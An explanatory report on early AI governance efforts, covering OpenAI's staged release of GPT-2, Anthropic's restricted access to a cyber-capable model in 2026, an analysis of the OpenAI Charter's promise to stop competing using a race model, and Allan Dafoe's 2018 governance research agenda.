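On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish a paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full model, the training code and the data. Three of the post's seven authors, Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the report on malicious uses.

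OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It had predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and it presented GPT-2 in its post as an experiment that might start a discussion of publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what to release, to whom and when. OpenAI was not sure that withholding the full model was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

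The plan to release GPT-2 in stages came later. In May OpenAI adopted what it called "staged release", together with sharing of the larger models with selected partners. The releases went as follows, with sizes as OpenAI later corrected them:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What accompanied the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and sampling code |
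| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four model sizes, about 250,000 for each size and sampling setting, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A model legal agreement for sharing with partners, and a technical report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

In May OpenAI judged that many others could already train a system as good as the 355-million-parameter model, and gave this as one reason for releasing it. The decision to release it therefore depended on both what other developers could do and the harm the model might cause.

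Four universities partnered with OpenAI to study the GPT-2 models. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full version. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A detector that mistook 5% of human writing for machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

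By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code written for the purpose and no actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat. The finding could mean that withholding the model worked or that there was little misuse to prevent. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because the half-size model had been public since August and people found its text almost as credible as the full model's. But less than three months is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool or for anyone to notice.

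### Who else could build it

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had publicly released a full-size model. Several had followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which makes language software, decided against releasing the large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar system. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, noting that others had already made models of that size public. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI often did not know whom to contact at another organisation, and that the conversations required speaking frankly about proprietary systems.

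Between the August release and November, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, and published their copy's trained parameters, or weights. They observed that a policy of delay depends on the model being hard to copy, and their own work showed that it was not very hard. Connor Leahy had also trained a copy but decided not to release it. In the *Addendum* to his post about it, he explained that even an imperfect copy might save somebody much of the computing needed for a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

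GPT-2 thus provides evidence for both halves of OpenAI's conclusion. Independent groups changed their behaviour without any agreement or penalty, whereas no one has shown that the Asilomar principle on racing had such an effect. Yet a single release was enough to make the model available to everyone. Larger models also came out, and by November OpenAI was continuing its staged release mainly to give the field a complete example of one. OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly nine months, but the delay had lost much of its protective value before it ended.

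### The argument over withholding

The EFF, one of whose staff had co-written the 2018 report, objected within weeks to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. OpenAI had called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a comparison the EFF thought was useless. In responsible disclosure, the person who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it and then publishes. Nobody could fix society's susceptibility to fake text, and OpenAI had set no release date. The EFF also complained that journalists had tried the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had listed dangers instead of doing a proper risk assessment. It feared that other companies would take the decision as permission to publish less, leaving "an arms race between corporate giants".

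In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs when few people understood that photographs could be faked, he wrote, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everybody has heard of it. Zhang accepted a short delay in releasing dangerous work if the laboratory committed to a date.

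His argument is stronger for forged news than for spam or phishing, where an attacker can send a million messages and needs only a few careless readers. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, replied that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. Jeremy Howard took a middle position in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He quoted the 2018 report's recommendations, agreed that decisions about release need people from several disciplines, and set out the case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

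OpenAI's later conduct met several of these objections. It gave academic partners access to the full model, their findings supplied some of the missing risk assessment, and it eventually released the weights to everyone. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating. The company also joined a Partnership on AI project on publication norms. But it had still decided alone what to withhold and which researchers got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

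### Restricted access in 2026

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic withheld a model for a more specific reason. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the model as its most capable yet but kept it from general release, offering access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competitor in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also have access. Participants use the model to find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to share what it learns.

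This combines three of the 2018 proposals. The weights stay with the provider and its cloud services, as in central access licensing. Only selected organisations can use the model, as in a sharing regime, although Anthropic chose them rather than a neutral board. Defenders get time to make repairs before attackers have the same tool, which is the purpose of responsible disclosure.

The EFF's objection to OpenAI's comparison is much weaker here. The maker of a web browser can fix its flaws, and Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of flaws that makers hadn't known about. In 2019 OpenAI could only describe what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic also published a detailed account of how the model finds and exploits flaws, so outsiders had more to judge than a list of possible harms. The EFF's other complaint, that a company was making such a decision by itself, still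 applies.

Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last. Willison (2026) quotes its warning on 7 April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to developers less concerned about safety. How long a restriction works depends on how soon someone else releases a comparable open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. For the full GPT-2, between six and nine months passed from OpenAI's announcement to the release from Brown. The interval can be far shorter if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. The same paper notes that serious study of a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years.

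Copying also gets cheaper. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20. He was introducing an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when.

The time rivals took to match GPT-2 may be a poor guide to Mythos, since a far more capable model could take longer to match. But even a few months' delay is useful if software makers use it to repair their products. In 2019 it was less clear what anyone should do with the time. The benefit will be uneven. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large corporations to obtain new defences early, and small firms, poorer states and individuals to wait until somebody built the protection into ordinary products. A repaired browser protects people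 once they install the update, but many older phones and household devices never receive updates.

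## The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing, 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after the report on malicious uses. The one-page document states OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and makes commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Much of it is as general as the Asilomar principles, but it includes a specific promise that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

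OpenAI was worried about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise is known as the assist clause, and commentators also call it "stop and assist" or "merge and assist".

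The assist clause would take OpenAI out of the competition, whereas the Asilomar principle on racing let teams keep competing. The clause also specifies a party, a condition and an action, so people can ask whether OpenAI has kept it. Whether they could agree on the answer depends on the wording.

### Which rivals qualify

AGI is the only term in the clause that OpenAI defines, and OpenAI changed the definition shortly before publication. In the draft Altman sent Musk on 2 April, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, AGI had to outperform humans at most "economically-valuable creative work". OpenAI then dropped the word "creative". A system that beats people at driving and bookkeeping but not at design is closer to AGI under the published wording than under the draft, so the change could shift the date at which a rival "comes close". Neither version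 specifies whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.

The Charter uses "value-aligned" to describe the people building an AI system, though the term usually describes the system itself. OpenAI does not specify whose values they must share. The phrase most naturally means that they must want AGI to benefit everyone, as OpenAI does, but almost every developer claims to want that. A stricter reading might exclude any company that answers to shareholders, or any government project. In 2018 DeepMind was the obvious candidate for OpenAI to stop competing with, but it is not clear that OpenAI's founders trusted it. In January of that year Brockman described the Partnership on AI as something Demis Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

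The Charter requires the rival project to be "safety-conscious", which is a weaker requirement than "safe". A team can worry a great deal about safety and still have a poor method, and the Charter contains no test, audit or minimum standard that the rival must pass. OpenAI could also interpret the term very strictly, since a laboratory can nearly always find something careless in a competitor's work.

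The promise applies only to a project that is both value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI made no promise about a reckless project that was about to build AGI, though a victory by that kind of rival would be the most dangerous. OpenAI might try to beat such a project, appeal to governments, or do something else.

The words "before we do" require OpenAI to compare its progress with a rival's, which is hardest when the two are level. Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that a rival has a 55% chance. The rival has come close, but arguably not before OpenAI, and a small error in either estimate would reverse the order. In the race model, safety is also lowest when leads are narrow, so the clause is most ambiguous when it would help most. The clause also doesn't cover the case of two qualifying rivals, where OpenAI could help one and harm the other,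 or help both and leave them racing each other.

### What OpenAI would have to do

In 2018 OpenAI had no commercial products and competed mainly by doing research, so "stop competing" fairly plainly meant ending its own attempt to build AGI. It's less clear whether OpenAI could have kept recruiting researchers the rival wanted, buying scarce chips, or working on systems just short of AGI. A company with customers competes in more ways, and could stop training its largest models while still selling the ones it had. OpenAI gave no end date, so it's also unclear what would happen if the rival stalled.

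"Start assisting" could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over the whole laboratory. Later descriptions suggest substantial help. Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. A draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 described OpenAI as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received less or nothing. The kind of help also matters. Extra computing power would mostly speed the rival up, whereas staff who test its systems for dangerous behaviour would make them safer without necessarily speeding up their development.

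OpenAI had good reason to leave the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Nobody in 2018 knew which project would come close to building AGI, or whether it would need money, people or computers. But the leading project would have to agree, and it may not want a competitor's help, particularly if that help gives the competitor access to its secrets. The Charter's wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI must still stop competing if negotiations fail. The parties would also be negotiating when each had the most to gain from holding out for better terms.

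### The trigger, and who judges it

OpenAI wrote only that a "typical" trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so it could choose a different trigger without contradicting itself. "Success" presumably means building AGI, though it could mean building it safely, which would be harder.

A 50% chance of success within two years is also less imminent than it may sound, since it works out at about 2.8% a month if the chance is the same every month. If OpenAI's estimates were accurate and it invoked the clause at exactly even odds each time, the rival would miss the two-year mark in half the cases, and OpenAI would have given up its own project for a rival that had not delivered. Waiting for near certainty would avoid this but leave little time for safety work. Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six months after the AI is finished would fit comfortably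 within two years, so the trigger seems a sensible compromise.

General forecasts about AGI do not establish whether any one project has met the Charter's trigger. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes Altman's statement that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". "Probably" means better than even, but a presidential term lasts four years, and Altman was talking about the whole field. If three laboratories each had an independent 25% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 58%, though none would be near the trigger.

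The Charter does not specify who decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. By default the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to judge a competitor's values, attention to safety and technical progress, and then conclude that it had lost to that competitor. OpenAI would know much less about the competitor's progress than the competitor did. The people deciding would also have their careers, reputations and, later, money at stake. An outside panel could have seen confidential evidence from both sides, but OpenAI did not propose one.

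Its 2019 draft gave a partial answer by letting only directors without a financial stake vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A decision to stop competing would surely be one of these. The rule does not address conflicts that don't come from shares, such as loyalty to colleagues, and it relies on independent directors having the technical knowledge to challenge the executives. By September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners, nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit also sat on the board of its for-profit company.

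### Where the clause came from

The emails and reports made public so far do not identify who wrote the clause, but they suggest that Dario Amodei was its chief advocate. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues. The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of notes he took at OpenAI, which show him arguing for the clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal report, in an article that To Vima republished in 2026, that Amodei was annoyed when Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it.

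Both reports seem to depend largely on the account of Amodei, who now runs a competitor to OpenAI. His notes are better evidence than a recollection because he took them while he still worked there. They support the claim that he pushed for the clause but don't establish that he thought of it. OpenAI said it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation.

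OpenAI had been discussing coordination for some months. In autumn 2017, according to To Vima's article, Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave the leadership a presentation on how a nonprofit laboratory could coordinate AI companies and eventually link them with the US government. The presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman suggested the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered resigning. Hagey and Jin do not connect this quarrel with the clause, but it shows that two of the Charter's contributors disagreed strongly about what coordination should involve.

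Brockman nevertheless made much the same argument as the clause two months before Altman circulated the draft. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". In his reply that evening, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman called for a major expansion, with custom hardware and a huge data centre. He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He wrote that OpenAI's fiduciary duty should be to humanity, and that it should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook because it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. People who used that slogan in the Cold War preferred Communist rule to nuclear war, and Brockman used it to mean that OpenAI would prefer a rival's victory to the world's destruction.

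The email suggests two motives for the clause. Brockman appears to have feared a race to the finish, and he also wanted a promise to step aside to make OpenAI look trustworthy to recruits, governments and other researchers. OpenAI also had little to give up by making the promise, since its best-known founder thought the laboratory was certain to lose. It therefore had reasons to publish the promise whether or not anyone expected to carry it out, though this does not make the promise insincere. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" within an hour of receiving the draft.

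### Leading and stepping aside

The Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This commitment may seem strange alongside the promise to stop competing.

The two commitments are consistent. OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI, so frontier research is a means to that end, and OpenAI could stop it once another project was close to succeeding. The promise would also mean little from a weak laboratory, because a competitor five years behind would not affect how fast the leaders work and would have little expertise to offer them.

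Keeping both commitments is harder. Frontier research needs money, and the Charter anticipates a need for "substantial resources". Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, estimated early in 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. He thought OpenAI could raise more as a for-profit company but warned that investors might push it in the wrong directions. Investors, employees and suppliers who depend on OpenAI continuing to compete have a reason to argue that the trigger condition has not been met. OpenAI promised in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, and the assist clause would be the hardest test of that promise.

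The duty to humanity fits the clause better. A fiduciary must put another party's interests before their own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. If a careful rival is about to succeed, a race that makes both sides careless harms humanity, the beneficiary, whoever wins. OpenAI could hardly claim this duty and then refuse to step aside. However, humanity as a whole cannot dismiss OpenAI or sue it for breaching this duty.

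The promise is in tension with OpenAI's commitment to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", because a merger between the two leading laboratories would put more power in one project. The requirement that the other project be "value-aligned" is crucial, since concentration is tolerable only if the project that benefits from it really intends to share. Armstrong and colleagues also favoured mergers between teams, but their model does not account for the harm of concentrated power.

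OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, and to share more work on safety, policy and standards. Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". An outsider would need to know laboratories' plans and capabilities to judge which was close to AGI. If every laboratory published less, leads might last longer, but the assist clause would become harder to apply.

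### A race with three teams

The figures below, calculated for this report, use the race model to estimate how much the promise might achieve. Neither OpenAI nor Armstrong and colleagues analyzed this case.

Suppose a leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.3 ahead of a third team, and enmity is 0.5 for both followers. In the model, a follower gains by overtaking whenever the leader's safety exceeds the follower's distance behind the leader divided by its enmity. This limit is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for OpenAI and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the third team. The leader must stay within the lower limit, so its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

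If the leader believes OpenAI will step aside, it only has to worry about the third team. Its safety rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster halves to 40%. If it doesn't believe the promise, it still has to guard against OpenAI, so neither number changes.

| Situation | Closest competitor the leader must guard against | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | OpenAI, 0.1 behind | 0.2 | 80% |
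| OpenAI promises; leader doubts it | OpenAI, 0.1 behind | 0.2 | 80% |
| OpenAI promises; leader believes it | Third team, 0.3 behind | 0.6 | 40% |
| As above, but with a closer third team | Third team, 0.12 behind | 0.24 | 76% |
| Third team also makes a believable promise | Nobody | 1 | 0% |
| OpenAI is itself the leader | Nearest rival, 0.1 behind | 0.2 | 80% |

OpenAI benefits from its own promise. It values the leader's safe success at 0.5, so its expected payoff rises from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But once the leader has become more careful, OpenAI could break its promise, reduce its own safety to just under 0.5, and win, for a payoff of nearly 0.5. The leader can work this out, so it has reason to doubt the promise. For the promise to work, something has to reduce OpenAI's payoff from breaking it by more than about 0.2, such as a legal penalty or the loss of staff who joined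 because of the Charter.

The comparison also depends on how OpenAI regards the leader. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would still rise from 0.1 to 0.3, but OpenAI would get nothing in either case and have no reason to keep its promise. Limiting the promise to value-aligned projects therefore makes sense, because OpenAI would value their success. But a leader that isn't sure whether OpenAI considers it value-aligned can't rely on the promise, and will keep cutting its precautions.

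With a third team only 0.12 behind, OpenAI's withdrawal improves safety very little, because the leader still has a close rival. OpenAI could do more by also assisting the leader. In the original example, if its help increased the leader's capability by 0.1, the third team would be 0.4 behind and safety would reach 0.8. An increase of 0.2 would allow full safety.

When OpenAI leads, the clause has no effect, because its nearest rival has made no such promise and OpenAI faces the same pressure as any other leader. The example also raises a problem for OpenAI's claim that it must be at the cutting edge. Had OpenAI never entered the race, the leader would have been 0.3 ahead of its only pursuer, with a safety of 0.6. If the leader believes OpenAI's promise to stop competing, the promise only removes the danger that OpenAI added by entering. To do better than that, OpenAI has to give substantial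 help, win the race with more care than others would take, or make safety easier for everybody through its research.

### Objections and replies

The promise binds only OpenAI, so a competitor could accept its help without having offered any. Such a one-sided promise may even encourage a rival to race harder for the lead. In the example, a rival that is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI can expect 0.6 if it believes the promise. If the two change places, OpenAI leads with a safety of 0.2 and the rival can expect only 0.1. Being in front is therefore worth 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.1 if OpenAI had promised nothing. The model takes capabilities as given, so it leaves out the extra effort that this difference might provoke.

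OpenAI can answer that a rival must be value-aligned and safety-conscious to qualify, so the promise rewards care as well as speed. It can also point out that it gains from stepping aside even if no other developer makes the same promise. Both replies are reasonable, but mutual promises would work better. If the rival made the same promise, safety would be 0.6 whichever of the two led, and leading would be worth 0.3 instead of 0.5.

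The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem. In 2018 the Charter was a statement on a website, with no penalty for breaking it and no outside body to judge whether OpenAI had. OpenAI offered a partial remedy when it created a for-profit arm the following year. According to the draft announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, investors and employees would sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. These agreements would weaken an investor's complaint if OpenAI stepped aside, but they would not give a rival or the public a way to make it do so. Tech Brew also reports that Microsoft obtained a veto over any such merger in its 2019 investment.

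Some of OpenAI's critics believe the clause has legal force. Not For Private Gain lists it among the safeguards that survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and the summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Tyler Whitmer, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, calls it "binding". State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are the most likely enforcers. But an attorney general would have to show that a particular rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, that it had come close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and that OpenAI had failed to respond. OpenAI could contest each of these points without contradicting the text of its Charter. A clearer trigger would help an enforcer more than a stronger statement that the promise is binding.

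Competition law might make it hard for OpenAI to keep the promise even if it wanted to. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to stop competing can be a crime, and the authorities can challenge a merger that would substantially lessen competition. OpenAI published the Charter alone, but the case-by-case agreements would involve other companies. OpenAI could reduce the risk by deciding on its own to withdraw and offering its safety research to everyone. In 2018 it could also have argued that it sold nothing, so its departure would not raise prices. Neither approach would be enough for a merger between two large companies, which would probably need official approval. That review can take a year or more, and the typical trigger allows only two years.

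## The Oxford research agenda, 2018

Allan Dafoe finished a first draft of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied why war has declined, directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. He mostly poses questions, over about fifty pages, whereas the Asilomar principles, the report on malicious uses and the OpenAI Charter all contain recommendations or promises. He warns in the preface that the document is neither comprehensive nor authoritative, and that it offers no strong advice on which questions to tackle first. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) nevertheless called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field's problems. These descriptions could both be true because the field was so small that his own centre had only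 five full-time researchers.

Dafoe wrote most of the text, but he thanks several people who worked on the earlier documents, including Dario Amodei, Miles Brundage, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The proposals of these years came from overlapping groups of people, so agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

To explain what the field is for, Dafoe imagines that, a year in the future, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military intelligence within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, how to make them safe, or what arrangements would stop firms and countries from racing for them. He wants the field to prepare for that situation and the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

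Dafoe describes four routes to catastrophe. AI could make dictatorships very hard to remove, it could set off a war between great powers, or its developers could fail to align it with human values. Even if none of this happened, competition could gradually force everyone to give up what they care about to keep up. In all four cases, most of the harm falls on people who did not cause it, which economists call a negative externality. A developer who bears only a small part of the risk has too little reason to reduce it, so Dafoe looks to institutions for a remedy.

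### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divides the research into three clusters, which he compares to the problems of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which determine what anyone can build. AI politics is like the conflicts among property developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is like the master plan that they might all accept.

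All three clusters concern coordination. Under the technical landscape, Dafoe asks whether outsiders could see that an AI system is safe, because external oversight depends on their being able to. Under AI politics, he asks what could start or end a race, and how much it matters who leads and by what margin. Under ideal governance, he asks what people would build together if they could cooperate well enough. He considers this cluster the least developed but thinks it is already useful, because powerful actors are more likely to cooperate now if they can see a long-term plan that suits their interests.

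Dafoe also thinks that some commitments are easiest to make early. For example, governments and companies might agree now to share future wealth from AI because they don't yet know who will own it, they care less about money that is decades away, and an extra billion means little to someone who already has a trillion. Joshua Greene made a similar argument for agreeing on the Asilomar principles early. Dafoe goes further and proposes building such commitments into institutions, which would make them harder to drop once somebody is rich.

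Companies feature in many of the questions, but Dafoe's discussion of how to avoid or end a race is mostly about states. He mentions in a footnote that several AI companies had introduced measures to govern themselves, and suggests studying why such schemes among private companies have succeeded or failed elsewhere. Dafoe gave companies a larger role in a 2017 talk in Boston, where he called the Partnership on AI "the site for governance today". He thought it might guide AI well in the near term, though he expected governments to become more involved eventually.

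Dafoe's agenda gives a reason to concentrate on states. If governments come to believe that AI has great military or economic potential, they may take over leadership of the field from companies and fund a much larger race. An agreement between DeepMind and OpenAI would then matter little, because their governments could override it. But this reasoning depends on a forecast that governments will take charge. While private laboratories remain in charge, the agenda is much less useful to them than to diplomats.

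### What safety costs

The need for coordination depends partly on how hard it is to make AI safe. Dafoe calls the relationship between effort and safety the "safety production function". In economics, a production function relates a firm's output to inputs such as labour and machinery. Here the output is the safety of an AI system, and the inputs include money, computing power, talent and evaluation time. A developer can also gain safety by making the system slower, less general or less capable, by limiting what it can act on, or by running an organisation where staff readily report risks. Dafoe gives no equation or data. He wants researchers to find out which inputs matter, and at what stage of development.

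He then describes the views that people in the field seemed to hold but often didn't state. The right-hand column below converts his percentages into time for a system that takes two years to build.

| View | Cost of safety relative to development | Added time on a two-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | One to ten weeks |
| Medium | 10–100% | Ten weeks to two years |
| Hard or near impossible | More than 100%, perhaps far more | More than two years |
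| "We don't know" | No estimate | No estimate |

A developer six months ahead of its rivals would keep its lead at any cost in the easy range. In the medium range, it would keep its lead only if the cost were no more than 25%. On the hard view, which Dafoe illustrates with a moon landing attempted without a test launch, no realistic lead would be long enough.

People who think the cost is medium may still disagree about whether anyone needs to coordinate, and Dafoe distinguishes four positions. Some believe companies already have the right incentives, just as bridge builders have reason to make bridges that don't fall down. Others expect the incentives to improve after a few accidents have led to lawsuits, angry customers and regulation. A third group thinks the incentives will never be quite right but humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. The pessimists believe developers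 won't be patient enough, because of profit, the pursuit of power, overconfidence and misperception.

Dafoe notes that learning from accidents requires recoverable accidents to come before an unrecoverable one. He thinks the pessimistic position is most likely to be right if reckless development produces no such warnings and safety depends on a long period of work at the end. The problem might then be manageable for a developer with two years to spare and almost impossible for one without.

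In his Boston talk, Dafoe compared this to testing a new drug. The conjecture was that developers who have the finished system and enough time can examine it until they are confident in it, but not if they have to hurry. He found this plausible and concluded that preventing a race was one of the main problems for AI strategy. A questioner thought two years was optimistic when philosophers had argued for millennia about what is good. Dafoe replied that the conjecture was only about whether one person who knows what they want could build a machine that pursues it, and that whether humanity could agree on what to want was a separate problem.

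The total cost is therefore only part of what matters. Dafoe's undated slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, used a wider scale of 10%, 100% and 1,000% of development costs. They also added several other dimensions, including whether safety work can proceed alongside development or only at the start or the end, whether developers can demonstrate to others that a system is safe, and whether the parties agree on what "safe" means. It may be harder to build an agreement around a cheap method that nobody can check than around an expensive one that leaves visible evidence.

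### Why a steep trade-off makes governance harder

Dafoe names two conditions under which safety would probably be manageable without radical new institutions. The first is that a developer gives up little performance to make its system safe. The second is that returns to performance are inelastic, meaning that small differences in performance bring only small differences in profit or power. If a translation program that is 2% better than its rival wins 52% of the customers, the rival can take some extra care without losing much of the market. If the better program wins nearly all of them, a developer that gives up even a little performance for safety would lose nearly all its customers.

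A small change to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the first condition. Suppose that each point of safety costs a team *k* points of capability instead of one. A pursuer that is *D* behind the leader must now go *D*/*k* below the leader's safety level in order to overtake it, and the same reasoning as before puts the leader's safety at

*s* = min(1, *D*/(*ke*)),

where *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 when *k* = 1, as in the original model. If safety costs twice as much, it falls to 0.2. If *k* drops to 0.4, the leader takes full precautions and the danger disappears, though the teams are as hostile and as close together as they were. Neither Dafoe nor Armstrong and colleagues carry out this calculation, but it fits his argument that a steep trade-off may require "more extreme solutions". Halving the price of safety does as much good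 as doubling the lead or halving the enmity.

The nature of the safety problem also affects which agreements are possible. Dafoe asks whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, politicians and other non-experts might judge the objectives, and inspectors might check them without learning many of the developer's technical secrets. He also suggests that, depending on the safety problem, governance might require protecting whistleblowers, including AI scientists in decisions, or negotiating a system's goals openly.

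### How races erode caution

Dafoe lists safety, transparency, accountability and democracy among the values that competitors may give up in a race. He worries that great caution before deployment may be close to necessary and sufficient for safety. If so, large rewards for moving first would push every competitor to be less cautious than safety requires.

Dafoe treats much of this as hypotheses to test. It seems plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but Dafoe asks whether that conclusion is robust. He points to a model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The answer matters for policy because, as Dafoe reasons elsewhere in the agenda, if close races are riskier, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. If races with a large gap were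 just as dangerous, such secrecy would lose the benefits of open research for little gain.

Governments may also be drawn into a race against their own judgement. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was not very significant. Within months, public alarm had nevertheless changed American technology policy and helped create the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe asked what might have the same effect for AI. He thought the closest event so far was the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo at the board game Go, mainly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where the game is highly regarded.

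### The danger of talking about a race

If public alarm can start a race, describing AI development as a race may also help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the risks of this rhetoric separately from the risks of an actual race. At Cambridge, Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Their paper won a prize sponsored by the Partnership on AI at a conference on AI and ethics, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*.

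Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the race rhetoric reflects real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced that it aimed for global leadership in AI. The dangers they consider include a greater risk of conflict and cutting corners on safety and governance. They also discuss how researchers could respond, and other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Dafoe cites the paper twice, once for the harmful effects of the race framing.

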